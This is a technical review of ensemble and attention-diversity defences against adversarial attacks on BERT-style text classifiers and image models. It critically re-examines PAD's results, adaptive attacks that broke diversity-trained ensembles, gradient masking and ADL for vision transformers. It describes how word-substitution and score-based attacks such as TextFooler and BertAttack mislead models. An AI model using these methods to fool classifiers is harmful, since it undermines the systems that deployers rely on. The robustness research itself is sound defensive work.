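High curvature and high row diversity can require different attention maps. If every word in "The film was dull" attends evenly to all four words, information has many routes between any two words, so curvature should be high, but the four rows are identical. If each word instead attends only to itself, the rows are perpendicular, but no words are linked. Training for higher curvature could therefore make the rows more alike. If Farzam and colleagues are right, it could still make the model more robust.

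## An ensemble with diverse attention under text attacks

PAD, the text-classification ensemble whose formula appears above, is the most direct test of whether a higher determinant makes a model harder to fool. Yang and colleagues start from the voting argument and the premise that only a small share of the possible changes to a text fool a model. As evidence, they cite *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that shares several authors with PAD. It tested a BERT classifier on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, and found that for about 91% of the reviews, the classifier stayed correct under more than 90% of the permitted word substitutions. If each sub-model fails on only a few altered texts, and those texts differ between sub-models, a vote should correct most of the errors. Yang and colleagues assume that failures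 are equally rare for typos and paraphrases, where the set of permitted changes is harder to define.

### Three sub-models from one network

PAD begins with a BERT or RoBERTa classifier that has already learned its task. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT with a different training recipe, and both have 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and about 110 million weights. These weights stay fixed. For each sub-model $m$, a small plugin changes the queries of the first attention layer to

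$$Q^m = (W_Q + \Delta^m_W)\,h + (b_Q + \Delta^m_b),$$

where $h$ holds the token vectors entering the layer, $W_Q$ and $b_Q$ are the original weights, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the plugin learns. It changes the keys in the same way and leaves the values alone. The sub-models therefore differ only in how much each token reads from the others in layer one. From there on, all three use identical weights.

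A token vector in these models has 768 entries, so each added matrix with its offsets has about 590,000 weights. Three sub-models with two such additions each need 3.5 million added weights, or about 1% of the weights in three separate classifiers. This saves memory and training more than running time, because PAD runs three copies of every input through the network.

Training uses the loss described earlier, with a weight of 0.1 on the determinant score, and the ensemble classifies a text by majority vote.

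### The attacks and the results

Yang and colleagues tested PAD on single sentences from film reviews (MR), longer film reviews (IMDB) and sentence pairs (SNLI), where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They report drawing 500 test items from each dataset. The attacks had to change less than a quarter of a text and keep its meaning similar, as measured by a separate sentence model.

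They compared PAD with four rival defences. The simplest, adversarial training, adds successful attacks to the training data. ASCC and DNE train on blends of each word's vector with those of its synonyms. The fourth is the method that Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, proposed, which replaces the classifier's last layer with several small output networks and weights them partly at random. These are the robust accuracies for BERT on MR:

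| attack | what it changes | no defence | best rival | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | characters, to ones that look alike | 52.5% | 53.5% | 55.5% |
| DeepWordBug | characters in important words | 61.8% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| TextFooler | important words, to synonyms | 33.0% | 72.2% | 72.5% |
| BertAttack | important words, to BERT's suggestions | 26.4% | 40.2% | 73.0% |
| SCPN | sentence structure, by paraphrase | 53.1% | 53.6% | 57.5% |

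PAD has the highest robust accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons, which cover two base models, three datasets and five attacks, and ties with adversarial training in the other. Its average lead over the best other method in each comparison works out at 7.7 points, below the 9.2 that Yang and colleagues report for its lead over the "state-of-the-art defense baselines". In the table above, the lead ranges from 0.3 points under TextFooler to 32.8 under BertAttack.

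Adversarial training might have done better with more data, since Yang and colleagues generated attacks for only a quarter of the training texts. They also tested BERT on the same type of attack it was trained on. BERT trained on character-level attacks reached 68.0% on MR under DeepWordBug, well below PAD's 83.5%, and BERT trained on paraphrases reached 56.0% under SCPN, close to PAD's 57.5%.

PAD's accuracy without an attack equals the base model's to two decimal places in all six cases. IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, so on the full test set a net difference of three correct predictions would have changed the reported accuracy. This agreement is surprising if the sub-models learned to classify in different ways. It could mean that the vote almost always gives the base model's answer on ordinary text.

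On IMDB, few random substitutions fool undefended BERT, but TextFooler succeeded against 87% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. PAD lowered this rate to 31%.

### How much could be sampling error?

A proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 500 items, PAD's 73.0% under BertAttack has a standard error of 2.0 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3.9 points. At 50%, where the error is largest, the interval is ±4.4 points.

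However, many of the published scores cannot come from 500 items, since a robust accuracy of 83.5%, for example, would mean 417.5 texts. PAD's published figures under DeepWordBug fit a sample of 200. If the ensemble first classified 185 texts correctly and the attack succeeded on 18 of them, the success rate is 18/185, or 9.73%, and the robust accuracy is 167/200, or 83.5%. The undefended model's figures for the same attack fit 500 items, with the attack succeeding on 147 of the 456 texts first classified correctly. On IMDB, several of the BERT scores fit a sample of only 100. Unless the scores are averages over several samples, PAD and the methods it was compared with seem to have been tested on different numbers of texts.

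The largest gains are much bigger than the sampling error, even with smaller samples. With 500 texts for the undefended model and 200 for PAD, the gain of 46.6 points under BertAttack has a 95% interval of about ±7 points. The gain of 3 points under VIPER could be due to chance, since its interval is ±6 points with 500 texts on each side and ±10 with 200. If both models were tested on the same texts, the comparison is more precise than this, but calculating the precision requires the number of individual answers that changed, which the tables don't include.

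The small gains are probably not all noise, because PAD beat the undefended model in all 12 comparisons under VIPER and SCPN, by 1 to 10 points. These intervals don't account for variation between training runs, which the main tables don't report.

### What changed when the design changed

Yang and colleagues chose the first layer partly because its attention weights correspond directly to the input words. They also tried the plugin in other layers of BERT on MR and found little difference. Robust accuracy was 85.5% ± 1.4 under DeepWordBug, 73.8% ± 1.1 under TextFooler and 72.0% ± 0.6 under BertAttack.

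They present this as consistency, but it fits poorly with their explanation of why PAD works, which is that when one word changes, the sub-models that attend elsewhere can ignore it. In a later layer, every token's vector already contains information from the other words, so sub-models that attend to different positions may still depend on the same word. If the protection came mainly from sub-models reading different words, the first layer should have had some advantage.

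Using five sub-models in place of three added about 2 points on average. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gain to diminishing returns.

The most relevant test of whether attention diversity helps varied the diversity weight, using values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 on MR with BERT. The lowest value was best for most attacks. Robust accuracy fell when the weight became too large, which the paper attributes to an imbalance between diversity and classification. The published results don't include the determinants that training reached, so robustness can't be compared directly with measured diversity. If a larger weight did produce more diversity, as intended, more diversity went with less robustness over this range.

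### The missing run

That list doesn't include a weight of 0, which would remove the reward for diversity but keep the plugin, the three sub-models and the vote. Without that run, we can't tell whether PAD's gain comes from the diversity, from having three classifiers vote, from the extra training, or from some mixture of these. The best weight in the sweep, 0.1, is also the smallest, so we don't know whether robustness would rise or fall between 0.1 and 0.

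Yang and colleagues have a reason to expect a fall, since they added the diversity term to stop the sub-models from becoming alike, and identical models voting together give the same answer as one model. But they don't report how similar the sub-models become without the term. With the term, attention in the one sentence they visualise stays broadly like the base model's but differs visibly in some heads.

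The nearest published substitute comes from Le and colleagues, who ran ordinary ensembles against TextFooler, DeepWordBug and a third word-substitution attack. The base model here is a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word. The accuracies are averages over three datasets:

| defence | average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| none | 0.27 |
| ensemble of five | 0.24 |
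| ensemble with Pang and colleagues' diversity reward | 0.28 |
| ensemble trained for diverse gradients | 0.36 |
| SHIELD | 0.54 |

Ensembling alone did not help, which counts somewhat in PAD's favour. Training that rewarded diverse gradients helped a fair amount, but rewarding diversity in the probabilities of wrong classes did almost nothing. This agrees with *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, which splits an ensemble's adversarial loss, to a first approximation, into the members' own losses and three diversity terms: one for gradients, one for predictions and a cross term. None of these terms measures attention, so diverse attention would have to work through one of them.

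Le and colleagues could not run the ordinary ensembles with BERT or RoBERTa because several copies did not fit in their graphics card's memory. But they did test RoBERTa with each of SHIELD's two parts on and off. One part weights the output networks at random, and the other searches for output networks with different gradients. Averaging their results over the same attacks and datasets gives 0.21 with neither part, 0.36 with random weighting alone, 0.43 with the search alone and 0.62 with both.

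This sort of breakdown, which PAD lacks, suggests that diversity can add some robustness to a transformer. The comparison still isn't clean, because the diversity part also chooses the size of each output network. SHIELD's diversity is in the last layer, after all the attention has been computed.

### Did the attackers see votes or probabilities?

PAD's attacks came from a toolkit that Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) describe in *OpenAttack*. They class TextFooler, BertAttack and DeepWordBug as score-based, meaning that these attacks use the model's class probabilities, and VIPER and SCPN as "blind", meaning that they generate changes without any knowledge of the model. This classification is consistent with the toolkit's documentation, OpenAttack's *Attackers API*, in which the three score-based attacks require a function that returns probabilities, while the other two need only the predicted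 label.

TextFooler ranks the words in a text by importance, deleting each one in turn and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. It then tries synonyms for the words, starting with the most important, and again uses the model's output to guide its choices.

Suppose three sub-models classify "The film was dull" as negative with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Replacing "dull" with "tedious" lowers these to 0.60, 0.55 and 0.52. An attacker who sees the average probability learns that it fell from 0.90 to 0.56 and that one more change may be enough to flip the prediction. If the attacker sees only the share of votes, it stays at three out of three, so the substitution looks useless and the search may abandon it.

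A user who attacks a custom model with OpenAttack has to write the function that supplies the probabilities, so either version is possible. Yang and colleagues define the ensemble's output as a vote but don't state what the attacks received. If the attacks received vote shares, part of PAD's measured robustness could come from hiding the signal that three of the five attacks depend on.

Hiding the signal that attackers follow can have an effect as large as PAD's. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) took a DeBERTa classifier (another relative of BERT) trained on the MR data and divided the scores entering its final softmax by a very small number. This didn't change which class scored highest, so every decision stayed the same. But it raised confidence to nearly 100% on almost every input, which left attackers with differences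 in confidence too small to follow. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, and under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 65.6%.

Those gains are an illusion, because the adversarial examples all still exist. Raina and colleagues report that the apparent robustness largely disappears once the attacker rescales the confidence to a normal range. This doesn't work on vote shares, because rescaling a count of votes can't recover the probabilities, but anyone with access to the sub-models could read their probabilities directly.

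PAD's results fit what one would expect from a hidden signal. Averaged over both base models and all three datasets, PAD gained about 31 points over the undefended model under the three score-based attacks and about 4 under the two blind ones. This is suggestive but not decisive, because ASCC, which involves no vote, shows a similar pattern. It gained 15 points on average under the score-based attacks and lost 1.5 under the blind ones. The blind attacks, VIPER and SCPN, may be harder to defend against. Yang and colleagues think so, because VIPER can produce text unlike anything in the training data and SCPN rebuilds the whole sentence.

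Running the three score-based attacks again on the average of the sub-models' probabilities would settle the matter with fairly little effort. It would also be a first step towards an adaptive attack, which PAD was never tested against. All five attacks treat the ensemble as an ordinary classifier, and none searches for a change that misleads at least two sub-models together. Such a change may not be hard to find when the sub-models share about 99% of their weights. *ProTransformer* does include an adaptive test for jailbreaks, using strings optimised directly against the defended model as well as strings transferred from another model.

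### Later work and newer defences

A limited search in October 2026 found no independent replication of PAD and no later method built on it. Comparing its published scores with those of newer defences is tempting but unreliable. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, give results for BERT on IMDB with 1,000 test items and a different attack toolkit. ASCC appears in both sets of tests and provides a check on how comparable they are:

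| defence | source of the scores | TextFooler | BertAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Yang and colleagues | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| ASCC | Yang and colleagues | 53.5% | 18.0% |
| PAD | Yang and colleagues | 63.0% | 57.0% |
| none | Bouri and colleagues | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| ASCC | Bouri and colleagues | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SMAAT (2024) | Bouri and colleagues | 77.9% | 60.8% |
| ART | Bouri and colleagues | 85.3% | 72.9% |

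The undefended models score about equally badly in the two studies, but ASCC's score under TextFooler differs by 34 points. That difference is larger than the gap between PAD and either of the newer methods, so we cannot rank the three from this table. Attack settings alone can shift the scores a great deal. On MR, undefended BERT kept 33.0% accuracy under TextFooler in Yang and colleagues' tests, but only 8% or 9% in Le and colleagues' tests.

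ART is still informative about diversity because it reaches high robust accuracy without encouraging attention maps to differ from one another. Bouri and colleagues train a single model. They compute an upper bound on how strongly each attention output can respond to a change in each input entry, and add the sum of these bounds to the training loss. This encourages attention to stay stable when the input changes.

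## Diversity-trained ensembles under adaptive attack

Yang and colleagues did not test PAD against an adaptive attack. Its determinant reward comes from earlier work on ensembles of image classifiers, and other researchers have tested those ensembles against adaptive attacks. Pang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% for one of them, but a stronger attack with the same perturbation limit reduced it to 0%.

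These classifiers are convolutional networks that share no weights, and the determinant compares their predictions, whereas PAD compares attention vectors. The re-evaluation therefore doesn't measure how robust PAD is. It does test an assumption behind both methods, that rewarding a larger squared volume spanned by the members' vectors leaves an attacker few changes that mislead the members at the same time.

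### The original results

Pang and colleagues trained ensembles of ResNet-20s, small convolutional networks with 20 layers, on CIFAR-10 and averaged their predictions. They attacked the ensembles with white-box projected gradient descent (PGD). With a perturbation limit of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels out of 255, robust accuracy was:

| training | three networks | five networks |
|---|---|---|
| no diversity reward | 23.4% | 37.4% |
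| entropy term only | 43.2% | not reported |
| entropy term and log determinant | 48.4% | 44.2% |

On unaltered images, the method made each of the three networks slightly less accurate by itself, but the ensemble's error rate fell from 6.78% to 6.56%.

With three networks, the entropy term accounts for about 20 of the 25 points gained, and the determinant adds the rest. With five networks, the total gain is 6.8 points, and the diverse ensemble does worse than its three-network counterpart. This may be partly because the entropy term has a weaker effect with more networks. The formula for the best correct-class probability divides the entropy weight by the number of networks, so with the weight fixed at 2, the optimum rises from about 0.59 for three networks to 0.75 for five.

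Pang and colleagues attributed the gains to reduced transferability. They built adversarial examples against each network in the ensemble and found that, after diversity training, these examples fooled the other networks less often.

### Signs that the attacks had stopped too early

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences, including this one. One of the things they found odd in the original results was that the diverse ensemble seemed more robust than a state-of-the-art adversarially trained model, at 30.4% against 27.8% for perturbations of 0.02. These figures appear to come from different attacks. Under PGD, the adversarially trained ensemble was ahead, with 32.8%. But the diverse ensemble did lead under two other iterative attacks, and that lead still needed explaining.

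The other oddity was that PGD was often weaker than the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10. The two attacks are nearly identical, except that PGD starts from a random point within the permitted range and the basic iterative method starts from the original image. The result is surprising because a random start can help an attacker.

Both attacks took only ten steps, each a tenth of the maximum permitted change to a pixel. An attack that starts from the original image can therefore move a pixel to the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. If it starts from a random point, about half the pixels begin too far from the limit in the desired direction to reach it. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had not converged, meaning that they had stopped before finding the most harmful perturbation within the limit.

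To check, they attacked the released three-network ensemble at the same limit of 0.01 and strengthened the attack in stages:

| change to the attack | robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 48% |
| larger steps | 26% |
| more steps, until further steps made no difference | 10% |
| several random starts per image | 7% |
| a second attack that starts from a misclassified image | 5% |
| repeats of the second attack | 0% |

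Running the original attack properly caused most of the drop in accuracy, bringing it down to 7% without the second attack, which was not yet available when Pang and colleagues published.

Another group's measurements agree. *DVERGE* (2020), which proposes a rival way to train diverse ensembles, reports 0.4% for three networks and perturbations of 0.02, where Pang and colleagues had reported 30.4%.

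Tramèr and colleagues write that some versions of the techniques behind the thirteen defences might still improve robustness, but that a convincing claim needs a strong adaptive test.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a common reason an attack misses adversarial examples. The defence does not remove them, but it makes the gradient too flat or erratic for a white-box attack to use to find them.

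He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied a simple defence that rounds every pixel to a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero. They therefore computed gradients on the network without the rounding, then tested the resulting images with it. On CIFAR-10, with eight levels per colour, they found an adversarial example for every image they attacked. The changes had to be about four times as large as without rounding, but they were still too small to notice.

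Diversity training has no rounding step, and Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in its loss function that would encourage masking. Even so, some published results for ensembles show typical warning signs:

| warning sign | why it is suspicious | example |
|---|---|---|
| Examples built on another model do more damage than a white-box attack. | The white-box attacker knows more and should do at least as well. | *DVERGE* gives Pang's ensemble of eight networks 4.9% under white-box attack and 0.4% under transfer. |
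| The starting point matters a great deal. | Two thorough searches of the same region should give similar results. | On handwritten digits, Pang and colleagues report 73.6% from the original image and 41.0% from a random start. |
| Accuracy stays above 0% under huge perturbations. | With changes of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. | Tramèr and colleagues note this for an ensemble based on error-correcting codes. |

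Another warning sign is a one-step attack finding errors that a many-step attack misses, because smaller steps can reach the same inputs. None of these signs proves masking, since an attack that stops too early can also produce them, but in either case the measured accuracy is too high.

For image classifiers, many researchers now guard against this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to fixed settings, varied attacks and automatic convergence checks, which the original tests of diversity training lacked. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out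 that one of the four attacks uses no gradients, so masking is unlikely to inflate the results.

A defence that scores well under AutoAttack still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. A brief search in October 2026 found no test from 2025 or 2026 of diversity-trained ensembles under AutoAttack, but the search was too narrow to rule one out and did not cover ensembles of vision transformers.

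### Attacks that never see the defence's gradients

Diversity training might still protect a model whose weights are secret if masked gradients were the only problem. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tests this with an attacker who can send images to the defended model but sees only the predicted class. The attacker trains a substitute network on those predictions, builds adversarial examples on the substitute, and tries them on the defended model.

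Against this attack, Pang's ensemble did slightly worse than an undefended network on CIFAR-10 and about the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Mahmood and colleagues could not explain why it did worse. Its failure to do better is less surprising, because diversity training makes it harder for an example built on one member to fool another, but this attack builds its examples on a substitute that imitates the combined answers of all the members.

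Seven of the nine defences tested raised accuracy by less than 25 points on each dataset. The largest gain, 66.7 points on CIFAR-10, came from BUZz, which, like Pang's ensemble, uses several different classifiers. Each classifier applies its own secret transformation to the image, and the system rejects the image unless they all agree. This lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 17 points. Being able to reject images may explain much of the benefit, since Pang's ensemble must classify every image. Several of the researchers who ran these tests also developed BUZz, so an independent test would be more convincing.

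### Members that differ can still fail together

He and colleagues had already attacked an ensemble built on the premise that no attacker could fool every member at once. One general classifier covered all ten handwritten digits, and each specialist covered a subset chosen from the digits that attacks most often confuse. He and colleagues combined the losses of the relevant members into one objective. For every image they attacked, they found a change that made the general classifier and all relevant specialists output the same wrong digit.

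The average change needed to fool the ensemble was 81% larger than for a single classifier. However, the attack on the ensemble had to produce a particular wrong digit, while the single classifier's figure seems to come from an easier attack that accepted any wrong digit. Some of the increase may therefore come from the harder goal.

He and colleagues also combined three detectors, which try to recognise and reject adversarial examples. Examples built to evade one detector also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. They suggest that this transfer is one reason combining the detectors added little protection. But a joint attack on all three succeeded with small changes to the inputs even though transfer was rare for some pairs, so low transferability is weak evidence that an ensemble can withstand an attack on all its members.

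*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examined three-network ensembles trained for diversity with Pang's method, *DVERGE* or *TRS* (2021). TRS rewards diverse gradients and smooth models. Members often resisted adversarial examples built on other members, but no member was robust to an attack on itself.

Some kinds of diversity seem to help more than others. Tests published with *TRS* give these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10:

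| ensemble | one-step attack, 0.02 | iterative attack, 0.01 | iterative attack, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang's method | 58.8% | 13.8% | 0.9% |
| diverse gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *DVERGE* | 63.8% | 39.1% | 13.0% |
| *TRS* | 44.2% | 50.6% | 15.8% |

*TRS* was the least robust of the four under the one-step attack but the most robust under the iterative attacks. Rewarding diverse gradients without also rewarding smoothness gave no protection against the iterative attacks. This agrees with the certification theorem described earlier, in which curvature can cancel the benefit of diverse gradients. If the gradients change quickly, directions that are diverse at the original image may not stay diverse a few steps away.

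*TRS* and *DVERGE* therefore provide some evidence that certain kinds of diversity make an ensemble harder to attack, at least with small perturbations. The evidence for *TRS* comes from its own developers, and neither method was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. Certified results, such as the gains from diversity-regularized training reported earlier, are safer because a stronger attack cannot overturn them.

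Contrary to He and colleagues, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue in *ATHENA* that many weak defences can form a strong one if they are diverse enough. They trained 72 classifiers for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100, each on images transformed differently, such as by rotation or noise removal. Against attackers who did not know about the defence, error rates generally fell as the ensemble grew, and mixing types of transformation usually worked better than using many versions of one.

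The gains were smaller when the attacker knew everything about the ensemble. Error rates were 10% to 20% below those of an undefended model, except with the weakest perturbations, where the ensemble did no better. That test used only a one-step attack, so it doesn't show how the ensemble would do against an iterative one.

### Combining diversity with adversarial training

Pang and colleagues did not present diversity as a complete defence. They argued that it complements adversarial training and tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 0.02:

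| training | basic iterative method | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| adversarial training with diversity reward | 34.0% | 36.2% |

These gains of 3 to 6 points are plausible because adversarial training, unlike diversity training, can make individual members robust. But the experiment appears to have used the same ten-step attacks that made diversity training alone look more robust than it was. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. This can happen when a defence weakens the attack that supplies the training examples, so the model never learns to resist a strong one. Tramèr's group did not test Pang's combination, so it is still unknown whether diversity adds anything to adversarial training.

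### What carries over to ensembles with diverse attention

PAD takes a majority vote, whereas Pang's ensemble averages probabilities, but an attack on the average can also defeat a vote. Tramèr and colleagues used such an attack against an ensemble of three networks that store numbers at different levels of precision and decide by majority vote. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% with perturbations of 0.031, while the original evaluation had reported 13.5% with larger perturbations of 0.1.

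PAD could be harder to attack than the image ensembles because text allows fewer changes. An image attack can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts until all the members fail, but a text attack has to replace whole characters or words, and each word has a limited number of acceptable substitutes. Some sentences may have no permitted change that misleads two of the three sub-models. The image results are a good reason to doubt robustness scores from attacks that ignore how an ensemble works, but they can't be used to predict how far PAD's scores would fall.

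Pang's penalty has also had a test without an attacker. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, compared several diversity penalties on corrupted images. Their own penalty, Sample Diversity, applies a log determinant to the members' outputs on images of random noise, so it does not ask them to disagree about real pictures. With five members and the most severe corruption of CIFAR-10, accuracy was:

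| weights that members share | no penalty | Pang's penalty | Sample Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.3% | 54.9% | 57.9% |
| the lower layers | 52.3% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| most | 51.2% | 51.7% | 54.5% |

Pang's penalty yields gains of 0.5 to 1.2 points, which are within the variation between training runs. Sample Diversity's gains are larger, at 2 to 4 points.

Mehrtens and colleagues conclude that diversity penalties are especially useful when members share weights, as PAD's do. The support for this comes from calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the corrupted images, Pang's penalty reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.0 to 12.6 points when members shared no weights, and from 28.5 to 17.1 points when they shared most of them. The accuracy results do not support the conclusion, because Sample Diversity improved accuracy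 most when members shared no weights.

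## Training vision transformers for diverse attention

A diversity penalty can also act inside a single model. Guo and colleagues trained image transformers this way to cope with noise, blur and bad weather. Adding a penalty and a new pooling module to a strong baseline lowered its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 46.1 to 43.7 and raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 83.9% to 84.3%. Corruption error is a model's error rate on each corruption divided by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, so the drop of 2.4 corresponds to about 2 percentage points of accuracy.

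### Attention that moves when the picture gets noisy

The baseline was FAN, a transformer designed for robustness, but its last layer showed the token overfocusing described earlier. When Guo and colleagues added random noise to an image, most of the attention shifted to a completely different set of tokens. Across ImageNet, the attention maps for clean and noisy versions of the same image had very low cosine similarity. Overfocusing also appeared in other transformers, including ones that label every pixel of a street scene.

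One suspected cause of the fragility is overfocusing, in which every row of the attention map depends on the same few tokens. If noise disturbs those tokens, every row goes wrong at once. But noise could instead damage the features that the model computes, and the shift in attention could be a symptom of that damage. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the attention and see whether robustness changes with it.

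### Pooling over neighbours

Token-aware Average Pooling (TAP) mixes each token with its neighbours before the attention layer. The module usually has four branches. One leaves the token unchanged, and the other three each average nine tokens in a 3 by 3 grid. The spacing between those tokens increases from branch to branch, so the widest grid spans 7 by 7 tokens. A small network sets the branch weights separately for each token, and the module outputs the weighted sum. TAP adds only 0.3 million parameters to FAN's 50.4 million.

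Part of TAP's benefit may have little to do with attention. Averaging neighbours smooths out noise, but it also removes detail, which blurred pictures already lack. The results partly fit this explanation. With TAP alone, the corruption error for Gaussian noise fell from 40.1 to 36.0, while the errors for defocus blur and glass blur each rose by about 1.1. But the error for motion blur fell by 1.8, which doesn't fit.

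### Penalising rows that look alike

The Attention Diversification Loss (ADL) acts on attention directly. It is the cross-row redundancy $R$ defined earlier, averaged over the model's $L$ layers and added to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} R^{(l)}$$

Guo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. Robustness improved steadily as $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 1, but was much worse at 10, probably because the penalty then interfered with learning the classes.

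Adding noise to a picture changed the attention maps far less with ADL. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because ADL on its own produced diagonal maps, in which each token attends mostly to itself. The tokens will probably do the same in a noisy picture, whether or not the model still recognises the object.

The heads also became more diverse, although the penalty compares only rows. In the model with both TAP and ADL, the average similarity between the maps of different heads was 0.27, compared with 0.63 in the baseline. Any gain in robustness could therefore come from diversity between rows, between heads, or both.

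### How much of the gain comes from ADL

Guo and colleagues trained FAN and RVT, another robust transformer, with each technique alone and with both. ImageNet-P measures how often a model's prediction flips as a picture changes slightly. In the table below, lower scores are better on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, and higher scores are better on the rest.

| model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
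|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN | 83.9 | 46.1 | 31.3 | 39.6 | 52.7 |
| FAN with TAP | 84.3 | 44.9 | 30.3 | 41.0 | 53.9 |
| FAN with ADL | 84.0 | 44.4 | 29.8 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| FAN with both | 84.3 | 43.7 | 29.2 | 42.3 | 54.6 |
| RVT | 82.6 | 46.8 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 48.7 |
| RVT with TAP | 83.0 | 45.5 | 30.6 | 30.0 | 49.4 |
| RVT with ADL | 82.6 | 45.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 49.8 |
| RVT with both | 83.1 | 44.7 | 29.6 | 32.7 | 50.2 |

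ADL contributes more than TAP. On FAN, ADL alone lowers the corruption error by 1.7 and TAP alone lowers it by 1.2. Adding ADL to TAP lowers the error by a further 1.2, while adding TAP to ADL lowers it by a further 0.7.

ADL's gains are also easier to interpret than TAP's. A model that improves on ordinary photographs usually improves on corrupted ones as well, so when both scores rise, as they do with TAP, the added robustness may just reflect a better model. Used alone, ADL raised FAN's accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.1 points and did not raise RVT's, yet it improved all four robustness scores for both models.

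The main weakness is that the published tables give a single figure for each model, with no spread between training runs. ADL improves the score in all 16 comparisons that the table allows, which makes it less likely that the gains are due to chance, but they involve only four pairs of models.

The size of the gain also depends on the threshold below which ADL ignores attention weights. The corruption error on FAN falls by 1.0 with $\tau = 1$, by 1.7 with $\tau = 2$ and by 0.6 with $\tau = 3$. Some of that variation could be chance. If so, choosing the setting that did best on ImageNet-C and then reporting the gain on the same benchmark makes ADL look somewhat better than it is.

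The gain is also uneven across the corruptions. Pixelation and the three kinds of noise account for nearly three fifths of it, and ADL was slightly worse than the baseline under glass blur, fog and changes in brightness. The same three researchers also developed RSPC, which aims to make the model less sensitive to corrupted patches. RSPC gave FAN a corruption error of 44.5 and an ordinary accuracy of 84.2%, almost the same as ADL's result, so a gain of this size doesn't require a diversity penalty.

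On two more standard transformers, DeiT-B and Swin-B, Guo and colleagues report results only for the two techniques combined. Corruption error fell by 1.9 and 2.5, but ordinary accuracy also rose by 0.4 and 0.6 points, so these results can't separate the effect of attention diversity from a general improvement in the models.

ADL also helped when FAN was fine-tuned to label every pixel of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The score here is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. Cityscapes-C adds artificial corruptions to these scenes, and ACDC has real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

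| model | Cityscapes | Cityscapes-C | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAN | 82.2 | 67.3 | 60.6 |
| FAN with TAP | 82.7 | 69.2 | 62.7 |
| FAN with ADL | 82.4 | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| FAN with both | 82.9 | 69.7 | 63.6 |

ADL alone provides most of the total gains of 2.4 points on Cityscapes-C and 3.0 on ACDC. The ACDC result is probably the most useful in practice, because the bad weather in its images is real rather than simulated.

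### Heads that respond to different features

Nicolicioiu and colleagues worked on a different failure, in which a model learns a shortcut that stops working. Their images are collages of a digit and a vehicle. In the training set, 90% of the images with a 0 contain a car, and 90% of those with a 1 contain a truck, so a model that uses only the digit can identify the vehicle correctly 90% of the time. In the test images the digit and the vehicle are unrelated, so it would do no better than guessing.

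Their penalty compares the heads' gradients. Let $g_{i,n}$ be the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the vector of token $n$, computed through head $i$ alone. It gives the direction in which a small change to that token would raise the score most by way of that head. For $N$ tokens, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \neq j}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos^2(g_{i,n},\, g_{j,n}),$$

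which is 0 when the gradients of every two heads are perpendicular at every token.

This penalty acts on which features heads respond to and has little to do with which patches they use. Suppose that token vectors have just two entries, one for colour and one for outline, and take the patch that shows a wheel. If the gradient there is (3, 0) for head 1 and (0, 3) for head 2, both heads rely on the patch, but head 1 responds to its colour and head 2 to its outline. The cosine between the gradients is 0, so there is no penalty. If head 2 instead has the gradient (0.01, 0), it hardly uses the patch, but the cosine is 1 and the penalty for this pair is at its maximum. A head can't avoid the penalty by relying on other patches, because the cosine ignores the length of the gradient.

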